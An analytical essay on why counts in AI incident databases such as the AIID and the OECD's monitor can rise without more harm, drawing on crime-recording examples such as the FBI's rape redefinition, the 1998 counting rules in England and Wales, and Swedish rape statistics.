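# What changes in crime recording show about trends in AI incident databases

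## How an event becomes a record, in crime statistics and in AI incident databases

Crime statistics are counts of records. Police officers enter offences in their official files under set rules, and a national agency adds up the entries to get the total called recorded crime. AI incident databases work similarly. Since about 2020, volunteers and researchers, and more recently automated systems, have collected accounts of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. Journalists and policymakers now quote the yearly totals as a sign of how much harm AI is doing.

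One of those totals comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that human editors review. Booth wrote in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that the AIID's reports of incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the total for 2024. In the same article, Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI.

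A count may rise by half because there is more harm, because more reporters are looking for the same amount of harm, or because a new rule turns one event into two records. Criminologists have worked for decades on telling these causes apart, and they can compare the count with a second measure of the same thing. AI researchers mostly lack a second measure.

### Recorded crime and the victimisation survey

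In a victimisation survey, interviewers ask a sample of people in households what crimes they have suffered, so the results do not depend on whether a victim called the police or an officer recorded the complaint. In the United States, police agencies send their records to the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, and the National Crime Victimization Survey covers a nationally representative sample of the population.

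Criminologists call the offences missing from police files the "dark figure" of crime. A July 2026 bulletin from the Presley Center, a crime research centre at the University of California, Riverside, says some victims don't report crimes because they fear retaliation, think the matter too small, or expect that nobody will believe them. Trust in the police is among the strongest predictors of whether a victim reports. These factors can change while the number of crimes stays the same, so recorded crime may well rise when a police force regains its city's trust.

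The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2023, according to the Presley Center, rape and sexual assault in American police statistics fell from 0.45 to 0.40 incidents per 1,000 people, while the survey estimate rose from 0.40 to 0.78. The bulletin's explanation is that victims reported, and police recorded, fewer incidents than occurred. That is plausible for 2023, but in 2022 the police figure was the higher of the two, which could not happen if the survey captured every incident the police recorded. Surveys also have errors. Some people will not tell an interviewer about incidents they did not report to the police, and rare offences leave few cases to work with. At 0.40 per 1,000, interviews with 100,000 people would find about 40 incidents. With so few cases, the near doubling of the survey estimate in one year is also somewhat suspect.

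The survey is useful because its errors have different causes from those in the police figures. A new police recording rule changes the police figures but not the survey results, so a sudden gap between them is a clue that the recording changed.

### The main AI collections

None of the main AI collections is a survey. Each depends on somebody first publishing or submitting an account of what happened.

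The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a report, and the site's *About* page asks people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway. Two editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide what goes in and group reports of the same event under a single incident number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles. Atherton made 3,336 of those submissions, or 57%, according to the site's leaderboard. By mid-November 2026 the highest incident number visible on the AIID's front page was 1828, which is not a count of incidents.

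The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, is far more automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes the events that carry an AI-related tag, and language models sort them into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly follow) and unrelated news. Finally, AIM compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the collection, and a model decides whether to merge them.

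The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in mid-2026. On 5 December 2026 it listed about 19,660 of the two together, some 5,100 more in roughly half a year, or close to 30 a day. Hazards made up more than a third of the mid-2026 total, so anyone who quotes the combined figure as a count of harms is including thousands of events in which, by the OECD's definition, no harm had yet happened.

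AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) describes itself as an independent, open, public interest initiative. Members of the public submit entries, which its staff check against a user guide. It also covers controversies, such as a backlash over a system whose owner keeps its workings secret. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) presents AIAAIC's definition of an incident alongside the AIID's. AIAAIC's definition requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes a harm that stays private, which the AIID would count as an incident its editors had missed. An undated beSpacific notice, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, quotes the repository's own page as giving more than 1,000 entries, but it is unclear when that count was made.

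The MIT AI Incident Tracker re-sorts incidents from the AIID, so it is not a fourth source. By November 2026 it covered 1,600 AIID incidents, which a language model classifies by type of risk, cause and severity, as described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. When the tracker and the AIID both show a rise, both charts are based on the same records. The Initiative warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that readers should treat its trends as only indicative.

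### The path from event to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel that an event must pass through before it appears in a public database. Most of its stages have a counterpart in the way police record crime.

Before a harm can be recorded, somebody has to detect it. A burgled householder notices the broken window, but a loan applicant probably doesn't notice when a credit-scoring model marks her down because of her postcode.

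Then somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, a step that isn't needed to record a burglary. Victims of a telephone fraud may never learn that the voice on the line was synthetic, in which case their loss does not enter any AI incident database. Even the incidents that are recorded often lack details. Booth found that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. This is because press coverage of a scam tends to name the platform where it circulated and not the tool used to make it.

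Reporting comes next. Mengesha and colleagues divide it into two steps. First, someone makes a record that survives, such as a company log or a court filing. Then the record reaches a person willing to disclose it. A firm can stop the process here with a non-disclosure agreement. In crime, this is the stage when the victim decides whether to call the police.

The report then has to reach the database. Most AIID contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, but sometimes an editor searches for incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through the local press. His search added a cluster of Kosovo incidents that international news had mostly ignored. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

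Finally, the report has to fit the definition of an incident or a crime. By 2022, two years after the AIID's public launch, its review queue had filled with reports that did not meet its criteria for an incident, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a second, looser category called "issues" to hold them. Police also have to decide which category a report belongs in. Sergio Diaz, a retired police chief whom the Presley Center interviewed, recalled a Los Angeles police official who considered moving unreturned rental cars from vehicle theft to larceny. Diaz did not know whether the change was made, but it would have lowered the closely watched car-theft figure without reducing the number of cars that went missing.

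The inclusion probability is the share of harmful events that become records, and it varies enormously by type of event. Mengesha and colleagues put a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle near the top and a biased credit model in a country where few people speak English near the bottom. They also point out that biases at successive stages multiply. Small changes at every stage can therefore produce a large change in the number of records. If, for illustration, half of events pass each of five stages, about 3% become records. If the pass rate at every stage then rises from 50% to a little over 54%, a change that would be easy to miss at any single stage, the number of records goes up by half.

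### The arithmetic of a rising count

Raw incident counts, in the analysis of Mengesha and colleagues, mix three things: how much people use AI systems, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how readily harm gets observed and reported. It helps to separate out one more, the number of records that each captured event produces. The count of records is then

R = E × h × p × u

where

- R is the number of records in a year;
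- E is exposure, the amount of AI use in which harm could occur, measured for instance in conversations or miles driven;
- h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure;
- p is the inclusion probability;
- u is the average number of records per included event.

E × h is the number of harmful events, which is what most readers want to know. Multiplying it by p gives the number of those events that were recorded, and multiplying again by u gives the number of records. The formula is true by definition and serves only to separate the possible explanations for a change in the number of records.

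Write it once for each of two years and divide the second line by the first:

R₂/R₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (u₂/u₁)

Growth in the count is the product of the four growth ratios. In an invented example, people use an AI system 10 million times in year one, and one use in 1,000 does harm, causing 10,000 harmful events. The database captures 2% of them and makes one record of each, so it adds 200 records. In year two, use doubles to 20 million, but the developer has improved the system and only one use in 2,000 does harm, so there are again 10,000 harmful events. Press interest has grown, so the database captures 2.5% of them. Follow-up stories now sometimes lead to a second record, so each captured event yields 1.2 records on average, and the database adds 300 records. The yearly count has grown by a factor of 2 × 0.5 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5.

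The count has risen by half, from 200 to 300, while total harm has stayed the same and each use of the system has become half as dangerous. Someone who saw only the two counts could not tell this case from one in which total harm also rose by half.

Real data allow a rough version of the same exercise. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025 (E). They estimated that the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 (E × h). Exposure tripled, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from 2 to 12 over the same period. Harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold and records sixfold, so on these figures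 the rest of the growth in records, a factor of about 3.6, has to come from changes in how events became records.

That factor is not very reliable, because the estimates extend OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and the counts of 2 and 12 are very small. The simulation that Mengesha and colleagues ran on their own uncertainties gave 59% to the interpretation that use grew and harm per use fell, gave 10% to the interpretation that both grew, and left the rest unclassified. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect after a year of lawsuits and front-page stories about chatbots and suicide.

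Because p is an average over very different kinds of event, it can also rise without any change in how editors or journalists treat any one kind. If harm shifts from credit-scoring failures that few people notice to chatbot conversations that end up in court, a larger share of all harm becomes visible and the count goes up. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which applies methods from disease surveillance to the AIID, accordingly treats its results as describing reporting patterns, not true incident rates.

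### False records and breaks in series

The identity leaves out false records, meaning entries that match no harmful event. Strictly, it needs a further term at the end for them. Police files contain mistaken and invented complaints. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes clear that the AIID holds allegations and that its editors do not rule on every factual claim. AIM also picks up trend pieces and articles about possible vulnerabilities. On 5 December 2026 it listed as an incident a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police had stopped before the victim lost any money. According to the automated explanation beside the entry, the harm "was narrowly averted".

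False and duplicate records can outnumber the real ones. In the chatbot study, AIM returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles that described a general pattern, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates affect u, and they are easy to find. For example, two AIM records dated 4 December 2026 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm is unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a fair lower bound on most kinds of harm. That seems right for the level of harm, but it doesn't help with the trend, because the lower bound can rise while the actual amount of harm stays the same.

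A break in series is a point where the method changed, so figures from before and after it are not comparable. Police figures for England and Wales have one in 1998, when the counting rules changed, and another in 2002, when the recording standard changed. AIM has one in November 2024, when language models replaced an older machine-learning classifier. The OECD is re-annotating the incidents and hazards it collected before then. This should make the labels consistent, but it cannot recover events that the older classifier discarded.

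The table shows which term each kind of change moves.

| Change | In crime statistics | In AI databases | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | More cars on the street to steal | More conversations with chatbots | E |
| Danger per use | Better locks | Better safeguards | h |
| Definition | A heading takes in more kinds of act | Editors admit kinds of harm they used to reject | p |
| Recording standard | Officers need less evidence to open a record | A classifier accepts weaker accounts | p |
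| Reporting and searching | Victims trust the police more | An editor combs one country's local press | p |
| Counting rules | One record per victim instead of one per event | Late articles open new records | u |

Changes in definitions can be counted as changes in p only if "harmful event" means the same thing in both years. Under this convention, p rises when a database starts accepting harms it used to reject, because such harms also happened before but could not be recorded. If it starts accepting events in which nobody was harmed, the extra entries count as false records.

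Incidents can enter a database years after they happen. The 148 incident numbers that the AIID added between May and July 2026 include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Counting by date of entry adds that arrest to the 2026 total. If analysts count by date of event instead, the 2021 total is still growing five years later, and the most recent year always shows fewer incidents than it eventually will.

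## Changes in the definition of what counts

If an agency widens a category, the category's count goes up that year even if people behave as before. Measuring how much of the rise came from the change requires counting the same events again under the old definition. The FBI did this when it redefined rape, but none of the AI incident databases appears to have done anything similar.

### The FBI's redefinition of rape

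The FBI's 1927 definition of rape was "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". The FBI's director approved a new definition in December 2011, and it has applied to national data since January 2013. It covers penetration of the vagina or anus with any body part or object, and oral penetration by a sex organ, whenever the victim does not consent. The change added male victims, anal and oral acts, and assaults with objects. The new definition also explicitly includes victims who could not consent because of drink, drugs, age or disability.

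The U.S. Department of Justice explained in *Attorney General Eric Holder Announces Revisions to the Uniform Crime Report’s Definition* (2012) that the revised definition of rape did not change criminal codes or charging decisions, and that most states' rape laws already matched the new wording. It also warned that the figures would probably rise without any increase in rape itself.

To estimate the size of the effect, the FBI counted the same 2013 offences under both the old and new definitions of rape. It could do this because police agencies that used its incident-based reporting system already recorded sodomy and assaults with objects under separate codes. The FBI's *Rape addendum* gives 26,994 rapes under the old definition and 38,250 under the new one, an increase of 41.7%. Of the 11,256 extra offences, 7,602 were sodomy, 3,043 were assaults with an object, and 611 were rapes of men.

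The FBI also published national estimates under both definitions. The 2013 and 2014 figures below come from Reason's *Rape Numbers Rise Along With FBI's 'More Inclusive Definition' of Rape*, and the 2012 figure comes from The Marshall Project's *Rape Is Rape, Isn't It?* (2015).

| Year | Old definition | New definition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85,141 | not in use | |
| 2013 | about 82,100 (worked back from the 2.4% rise in 2014) | 113,695 | about 38% |
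| 2014 | 84,041 | 116,645 | 38.8% |

Someone who compared the 2012 figure with the 2013 figure under the new definition would conclude that recorded rape rose by a third in a year. Under the old definition, it fell by almost 4%. Between 2013 and 2014, the count rose 2.4% under the old definition and 2.6% under the new one. So the redefinition changed the level a lot but the trend very little, except across the year of the change.

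Because the same events were counted under both the old and new rules, anyone can calculate a bridging factor by dividing the new count by the old one. Here the factor is about 1.39. Dividing the new 2013 figure by it gives roughly 82,000, which can be compared with the 2012 figure.

Even when a definition changes, some of the increase in a series may be real. Vice's *One Violent Crime in the US Keeps Trending Up While Others Drop* gives the FBI's estimate of rapes in 2018 as 139,380, 23% more than in 2013 under the same definition. The increase would be 64% if measured from the 2012 figure, which used the old definition.

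### How good the bridging factor is

The factor is less certain than its decimal places suggest. The two national series are not independent counts. The form in the FBI's *Reporting Rape in 2013* (2013) had room for both figures, but according to GSA's *Indicator 5.2.1*, a US government page on these estimates, agencies submitted data under only one definition. The FBI then estimated the other figure using proportions from the incident-based records. The 38.8% gap therefore mostly repeats the recount's result and does little to confirm it. Only 38% of agencies reported incident-based data in 2013, and the FBI cautioned that nobody had shown those agencies to be representative of the country.

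The recount also probably misses the effect of dropping the word "forcibly". Its old-definition column includes every rape of a woman in the incident-based records, even if the victim was incapable of consenting. Supporters of the revision expected it to add cases in which the offender used drugs or alcohol. But in its manual, the FBI scored the rape of a drugged student as a rape under the old definition too. Some police departments presumably read "forcibly" more strictly than the FBI did, and for them the real factor would be higher.

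The gap between the old and new definitions may also change over time. *Measurement Matters*, an article in the journal *Sexual Abuse*, used 20 years of incident-based data and found that the old definition had excluded 40% of sexual assaults. The FBI's recount implies 29%, perhaps because the two analyses covered different offences. The article also found that the gap had grown over the years, so a conversion factor measured in 2013 may be wrong for 1995. Even so, the old category and the newly included assaults had much the same year-to-year trends.

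The victimisation survey is a rough outside check, because the FBI's definition governs only what police report. In *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2011–2020*, Morgan and Thompson (2022) show the police figure rising from 0.3 to 0.4 rapes per 1,000 people between 2012 and 2013, and mention the new definition in a footnote. Over the same year, the survey estimate for rape and sexual assault fell from 1.3 to 1.1 per 1,000, a change well within sampling error. The survey therefore shows no jump, though it is too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

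Keeping two definitions in use also led to a mistake. The FBI stopped collecting figures under the old definition in 2017. Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) reproduces a message in which the FBI admitted that its public data site had added together the counts under the two definitions for 2017 to 2023. The site showed 1,346,134 rapes for those years, when the correct number was 891,094. The site also showed a 23% rise in rapes between 2017 and 2022, while the corrected figures rose only 2%.

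The break now also affects the FBI's more widely quoted estimates of total violent crime. The estimates for 2013 to 2024 use the new definition of rape, while those for 2005 to 2012 use the old one. Judging by the 2014 figures, this adds a step of about 3% to the total in 2013. The step is small because rape is a small part of violent crime, but it is large enough to turn a slight fall into a rise.

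### The AIID's growing set of rules

The AIID has never had a single dated change of definition like the FBI's. Its founders modelled it partly on aviation safety, where an accident involves substantial damage or death, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. Aviation has settled definitions, but computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what artificial intelligence is. The AIID's *Defining an "AI Incident"* therefore describes the criteria as adaptive, with editors accepting or rejecting reports under a growing set of rules.

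In December 2022 the short definition of an incident was "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* gives three examples of reports that did not describe any such event. One was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned that deepfakes endangered online relationships but gave no specific case. The third was a demonstration that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. Such reports became "issues", which the editors defined as alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

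The new category made the database larger without adding to the number of incidents, then slightly over 400. The reports placed in it had been waiting in a queue and had never counted as incidents. If the split affected later incident counts at all, it probably lowered them, because editors who can put a weak report in another category have less reason to stretch the definition of an incident to fit it. The split is therefore a poor explanation for the 50% rise that Booth reported between 2022 and 2024.

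The short definition has hardly changed since, though it now specifies harm "to people, property, or the environment". Most of the change has been in the detailed rules, which Atherton and McGregor expanded substantially in version 2 of the Editor's Guide, dated 1 October 2026.

To decide whether AI was involved, editors now ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event is not an AI incident. The system doesn't have to be the main cause. But if a company's AI programme leaks employee data because of ordinary faulty access controls, editors leave the leak out of the AIID, since no AI component caused it.

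Many kinds of harm can count, but the test is stricter about whether anything of consequence happened. Damage to a reputation can qualify, and so can a court filing with invented citations that a lawyer later corrects. An outage that leaves thousands of people without a chatbot does not qualify unless it causes more than inconvenience. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

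The effect of these rules on the trend is unclear. Excluding outages lowers the count if editors used to admit them. The guide's new labels for harm to privacy and to "epistemic integrity" (people's ability to tell what is true) might encourage editors to admit more incidents. Much of version 2 describes what editors were already doing, so its date does not show when their practice changed. A small editorial team may well apply its rules more consistently than the roughly 18,000 police agencies that report to the FBI. But nobody can calculate a bridging factor for the AIID without recounting old submissions under the new rules.

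The guide applies by default to new incidents and to those that editors are revising. Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of older entries to be a separate project with a defined scope. An incident that editors accepted under looser rules in 2021 can therefore stay in the database while they reject a similar one in 2026. The guide also lets editors depart from its rules when following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

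### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD published its current definitions in May 2024, in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
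- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of them.

The OECD's hazards are similar to the AIID's issues, but they also include near misses, which the AIID counts as incidents. Neither of the OECD's totals therefore matches the AIID's number of incidents. The OECD's total for incidents leaves out near misses, and its combined total for incidents and hazards includes many events that never came close to harming anyone.

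The OECD's definition also covers the development of AI systems, so harm done while a company is building a model can count. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* quotes a shorter OECD definition that doesn't mention intellectual property or critical infrastructure. The OECD also lets governments choose which incidents and hazards to address, so two countries could both follow its definitions and still produce counts that aren't comparable.

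### How the databases treat borderline reports

Three reports show how much the choice of definition matters. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* takes two of them from AIAAIC, one about OpenAI's scraping of YouTube to train GPT-4 and one about ChatGPT starting to produce gibberish. The third is about the romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim paid. The table's entries for the AIID and the OECD are based on their published definitions, except where the table mentions an actual listing.

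| Report | AIAAIC | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI scrapes YouTube for training data | Listed | Outside scope, because collecting training data is not enough | Incident if the scraping broke intellectual property law |
| ChatGPT produces gibberish | Listed | Not an incident unless it had harmful consequences | Not an incident without one of the listed harms |
| Bank staff and police stop a romance scam | Doubtful, since the victim lost nothing | Incident (near harm), if AI played a part in the deception | Hazard by definition, but the OECD's monitor lists it as an incident |

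Whether the scraping case counts as an incident depends on what role AI has to play. The AIID requires an AI system to have helped cause the harm, but here people were collecting material to build one. Under the OECD's definition, development is enough if it leads to a listed harm, so the answer depends on whether the scraping infringed copyright. The gibberish case depends on whether confusing output does any harm when nobody relies on it.

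The scam's label in the OECD's monitor does not match the OECD's own definition, which shows that a written definition doesn't determine how a database will label an event. The AIID could reasonably accept the same scam, because bank staff, who were outside the system, prevented the loss.

If all three reports arrived in the same week, AIAAIC would add at least two entries and the AIID probably one. The OECD's incident count would rise by between zero and two, depending on the copyright question and on whether the scam kept its label. These differences can add up over thousands of reports. In May 2024 AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AIID had 657 incidents. Differences in scope probably explain part of that gap, but the databases also have different contributors, and nobody has measured how much each factor matters.

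### Additions, transfers and removals

A new definition distorts a total when it includes events that were previously left out. If the AIID began to accept disputes over training data, its yearly count would rise even if companies scraped no more than before. The effect on growth is largest in the year of the change. After that, the count stays higher, but growth rates are again comparable with those before the change as long as the new kind of event grows about as fast as the rest.

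Moving events from one heading to another changes the breakdown but not the combined total. If the OECD relabelled 100 incidents as hazards, its combined figure would stay the same, but a chart of incidents alone would show 100 fewer harms. In the incident-based crime records, the redefinition of rape mostly moved existing sex offences under the heading of rape, and the number of sex offences stayed the same. In the FBI's older summary statistics, however, it added offences to both the rape count and total violent crime.

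Removing records lowers the total and can hide real growth. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to reclassify or remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. One such correction hardly affects the trend, but a stricter rule can change it if editors apply the rule only to new reports. Suppose a database adds 200 incidents a year, 20 of them service outages, and then stops accepting outages. The next year's count falls to 180 even though incidents are as frequent as before. If the editors also delete the old outages, every year's count falls to 180 and the trend is flat again.

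Applying a looser rule to earlier years is harder, because the editors need the reports they originally rejected. The AIID's list of issues keeps reports that failed the incident test, so if the editors ever relax that test, they could count at least some of the older reports that would then pass.

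## Changes in how one event is counted

Even when everyone agrees that an event is a crime or an AI incident, the same harm can produce different numbers of records, depending on the counting rules. Suppose a man beats his partner ten times over a year and also injures three strangers in a pub fight. Until April 1998, police in England and Wales would probably have made two records, one for the series of beatings and one for the fight. After that date they would have made four, because each stranger now counted separately. Swedish police would make thirteen.

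The counting unit is what one record stands for, such as a victim, an act, an event or a news story. Changing the unit changes u, the number of records per event.

### The 1998 counting rules in England and Wales

On 1 April 1998, the Home Office, the British ministry then responsible for crime statistics, added 24 offences to the list that police had to report to it, including common assault, drug possession, child cruelty and dangerous driving. It also required police to record one crime per victim. They had previously worked on the principle of one crime per incident, as Keenan explains in *Great Expectations*.

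The new principle had limits, and a minister had told Parliament only that the rules would "move closer to" one crime per victim (Hansard, 1998). Keenan points out that when an offender committed several offences against one victim in one incident, police still counted only the most serious. A long series of offences by the same person against the same victim also produced a single record.

The Home Office published the first year's figures under both sets of rules. Keenan gives the totals:

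| | 1997/98, old rules | 1998/99, old rules | 1998/99, new rules | New ÷ old, 1998/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded crime | 4,545,337 | 4,481,817 | 5,109,104 | 1.14 |
| Violence against the person | 256,070 | 230,756 | 502,793 | 2.18 |

Under the old rules for both years, recorded crime fell 1.4% and violence fell by a tenth. Comparing the figures under the new rules with the previous year's shows total crime rising 12% and violence almost doubling. *Rise in number of crimes*, Donnelly's newspaper report from the day after the figures were published, gave both versions of the total and quoted the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, as saying that "fewer crimes means fewer victims".

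The bridging factor of 1.14 combines the effects of the longer list of offences and the new counting unit, but the breakdown by type of offence allows a rough split. Violence accounted for about 272,000 of the 627,000 extra records. Much of that must come from the longer list, because common assault had been left off the list for ten years. Drug possession added perhaps 110,000 more, judging by the following year's figures in the Home Office's *Criminal Statistics England and Wales 1999* (2000). That leaves about 240,000 records, a little over 5% of the old total, for the new unit and for smaller additions to the list, such as criminal damage worth less than £20. The new unit may have added more than this, because some of the extra violence records must come from counting each victim of a brawl, but the longer list probably still accounts for more than half of the 14% increase.

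The effect also varied by type of crime. In its chapter on firearms, the Home Office judged that the changes had probably made little difference to the numbers of gun homicides, robberies and burglaries. But fraud was "particularly affected". This makes sense if crimes are counted by victim, since a fraudster may cheat dozens of people with the same trick, while a burglar usually breaks into one household at a time.

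The break in series was also less sharp than the date suggests. Recorded violence rose another 16% in 1999/2000, even though the figures for that year and the year before were both on the new rules, and the Home Office thought that some of this was a delayed reaction to the change. Common assault rose 28% and harassment 25%. Violence in the national victimisation survey fell by 20% between 1995 and 1999. If some police forces took more than a year to adopt the new rules, a bridging factor measured in the first year is too low for the second. *International comparisons of criminal justice statistics 1999* nevertheless seems to have used the same factor for both years. Its adjusted total for 1999/2000 is 4,650,328, which is the recorded 5.3 million divided by 1.14.

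The Home Office could estimate the old-rules figures for 1998/99 only from samples of records, which were too small to give meaningful results for individual police forces. So a newspaper in Manchester or Cardiff could not reliably tell how much of the local increase came from the new rules. Nationally, a minister estimated that the 1998 rules raised the count by 14% and the 2002 recording standard raised it by 10% (Hansard, 2004). Together, these would raise the count by about a quarter with no change in crime.

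### Swedish rape statistics

England and Wales changed their unit for counting crimes on a known date. Sweden's unit differs from those of many other European countries, which causes problems mainly when people compare countries.

In 1996 Swedish police recorded rape at almost three times the European average rate. Between 2013 and 2017, Sweden and England and Wales had the highest recorded rates in Europe, according to the EU's statistics agency. *Reported and cleared rapes in Europe* (Holmberg and Lewenhagen, 2020), a study for Brå, the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, examined whether such figures are comparable between countries.

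If a woman reports that her husband raped her on many occasions, Swedish statistics count each occasion as an offence, whereas many other countries would count one. Swedish police also record every reported rape, even if they later conclude that no crime occurred. Police in many other countries leave such reports out. Brå adds that Sweden usually counts attempts together with completed crimes, while some countries record attempts separately or ignore them. These practices also apply to other crimes, and Brå's *How common is rape in Sweden compared to other European countries* (2011) gives them as part of the reason Sweden registered ten times as many assaults as Greece.

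Sweden has also widened its legal definition of rape more than once. A 2005 law reclassified sex with someone who is asleep or very drunk as rape instead of the lesser offence of sexual abuse. Reported rapes more than doubled between 2004 and 2009, to almost 6,000, according to Global Issues' *Rape, As Sweden Redefines It* (2011). The Local, an English-language Swedish news site, reported that Brå attributed the rise just after 2005 largely to the new definition. In 2018 Sweden adopted a law based on consent, which Holmberg and Lewenhagen expected to affect the count again.

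Widening the definition of a crime adds more records where each act is counted separately. If a new law covers a kind of abuse that one victim suffered 50 times, it can add 50 records in Sweden, but only one in a country that counts a series as a single offence.

In *Difficult to compare rape statistics in European countries* (2020), Brå recalculated the 2016 figures as if Sweden had Germany's law and statistical practice. The number of reported rapes would fall by three quarters, which would put Sweden around the middle of the European table. In about 40% of the rapes of women reported in Sweden that year, the offender used no violence but exploited a victim who was, for instance, heavily intoxicated. Assuming the German definition excluded all of these, the law inflates the Swedish figure by a factor of about 1.7, and the counting and recording practices inflate it by a further factor of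 about 2.4. The second factor combines the effects of counting each act and recording every report, so it is an upper limit on the effect of the counting unit.

The survey evidence is broadly in line with the recalculation. In a 2012 survey of women across the EU, 11% of Swedish respondents said they had been raped since the age of 15. The figures ranged from 3% in Croatia to 14% in the Netherlands, and ten of the 27 countries fell between 10% and 12%. Holmberg and Lewenhagen warn that such surveys have weaknesses in their sampling and methods. Even after adjustment, Sweden has more reported rapes than countries such as Spain, Poland and Greece, and they could not determine whether more rapes happen there or Swedish women are more willing to report them.

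The counting unit also affects any ratio that uses the count. In 2017 German police "cleared" 80% of reported rapes and Swedish police 11%. Part of the gap arises because countries define "cleared" differently. Some require only a suspect, while Sweden requires a prosecution. But a country that enters more records per event also lowers its clearance rate, because it divides its cleared cases by a larger total. After Holmberg and Lewenhagen adjusted for these differences, both countries had an average clearance rate of 7% for 2013 to 2017.

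A counting rule that stays the same distorts the level of a series much more than its trend. For example, Sweden's practice of counting each act separately can't by itself explain why Swedish figures rose after 2015, unless victims were reporting more acts each. According to The Local, the share of people in the Swedish victimisation survey who had suffered sexual assaults other than violent rape more than doubled, to just under 2.5%, so at least some of the later rise in recorded sexual crime may be real.

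### Variants and clusters in the AIID

By December 2022, the AIID's editors expected generative AI to cause so many incidents that the curve of incident counts would "soon become vertical". In response, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* introduced the "variant", an incident that involves the same causes and AI systems as one already in the database and results in similar harms. The editors planned to collect variants under the original incident, starting with harmful text from generative models. Developers could then use these examples in safety tests.

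This is nearly the opposite of the Swedish practice. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 10,000 people, and the editors treat every case after the first as a variant, the incident count rises by one. Such a count is useful to an engineer who wants to know how many different things go wrong. It would be a poor measure of harm, because it would level off as a faulty product reached more people. It is unclear how much the AIID has used the category. Two years later, the editors still wrote that the AIID had "proposed" it.

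*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, examined the cases that gave editors the most trouble, and found two problems that directly affect what counts as one incident. One is multiplicity, where the same system harms many people in nearly the same way. The database has separate entries for some accidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, including a pile-up in a tunnel, but a single entry for a US safety investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports of an investigation often lack the details needed to separate the crashes, so a dozen crashes might add twelve incidents to the count or one, depending largely on how regulators and journalists had grouped them.

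The other problem is deciding when an incident happened. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell exactly when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children had gone into foster care. The AIID records the scandal as one entry, Incident 101. Counting each family separately would have produced a far higher count, and spreading the harm over the years in which it occurred would also have changed the trend.

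Disinformation campaigns raise both problems at once. The AIID has one entry for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, a campaign made up of many pieces of content, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors record a separate incident when there is enough reporting on a single event, and otherwise describe the wider campaign. This is a sensible way to edit, but it means the counting unit gets smaller when journalists write in more detail.

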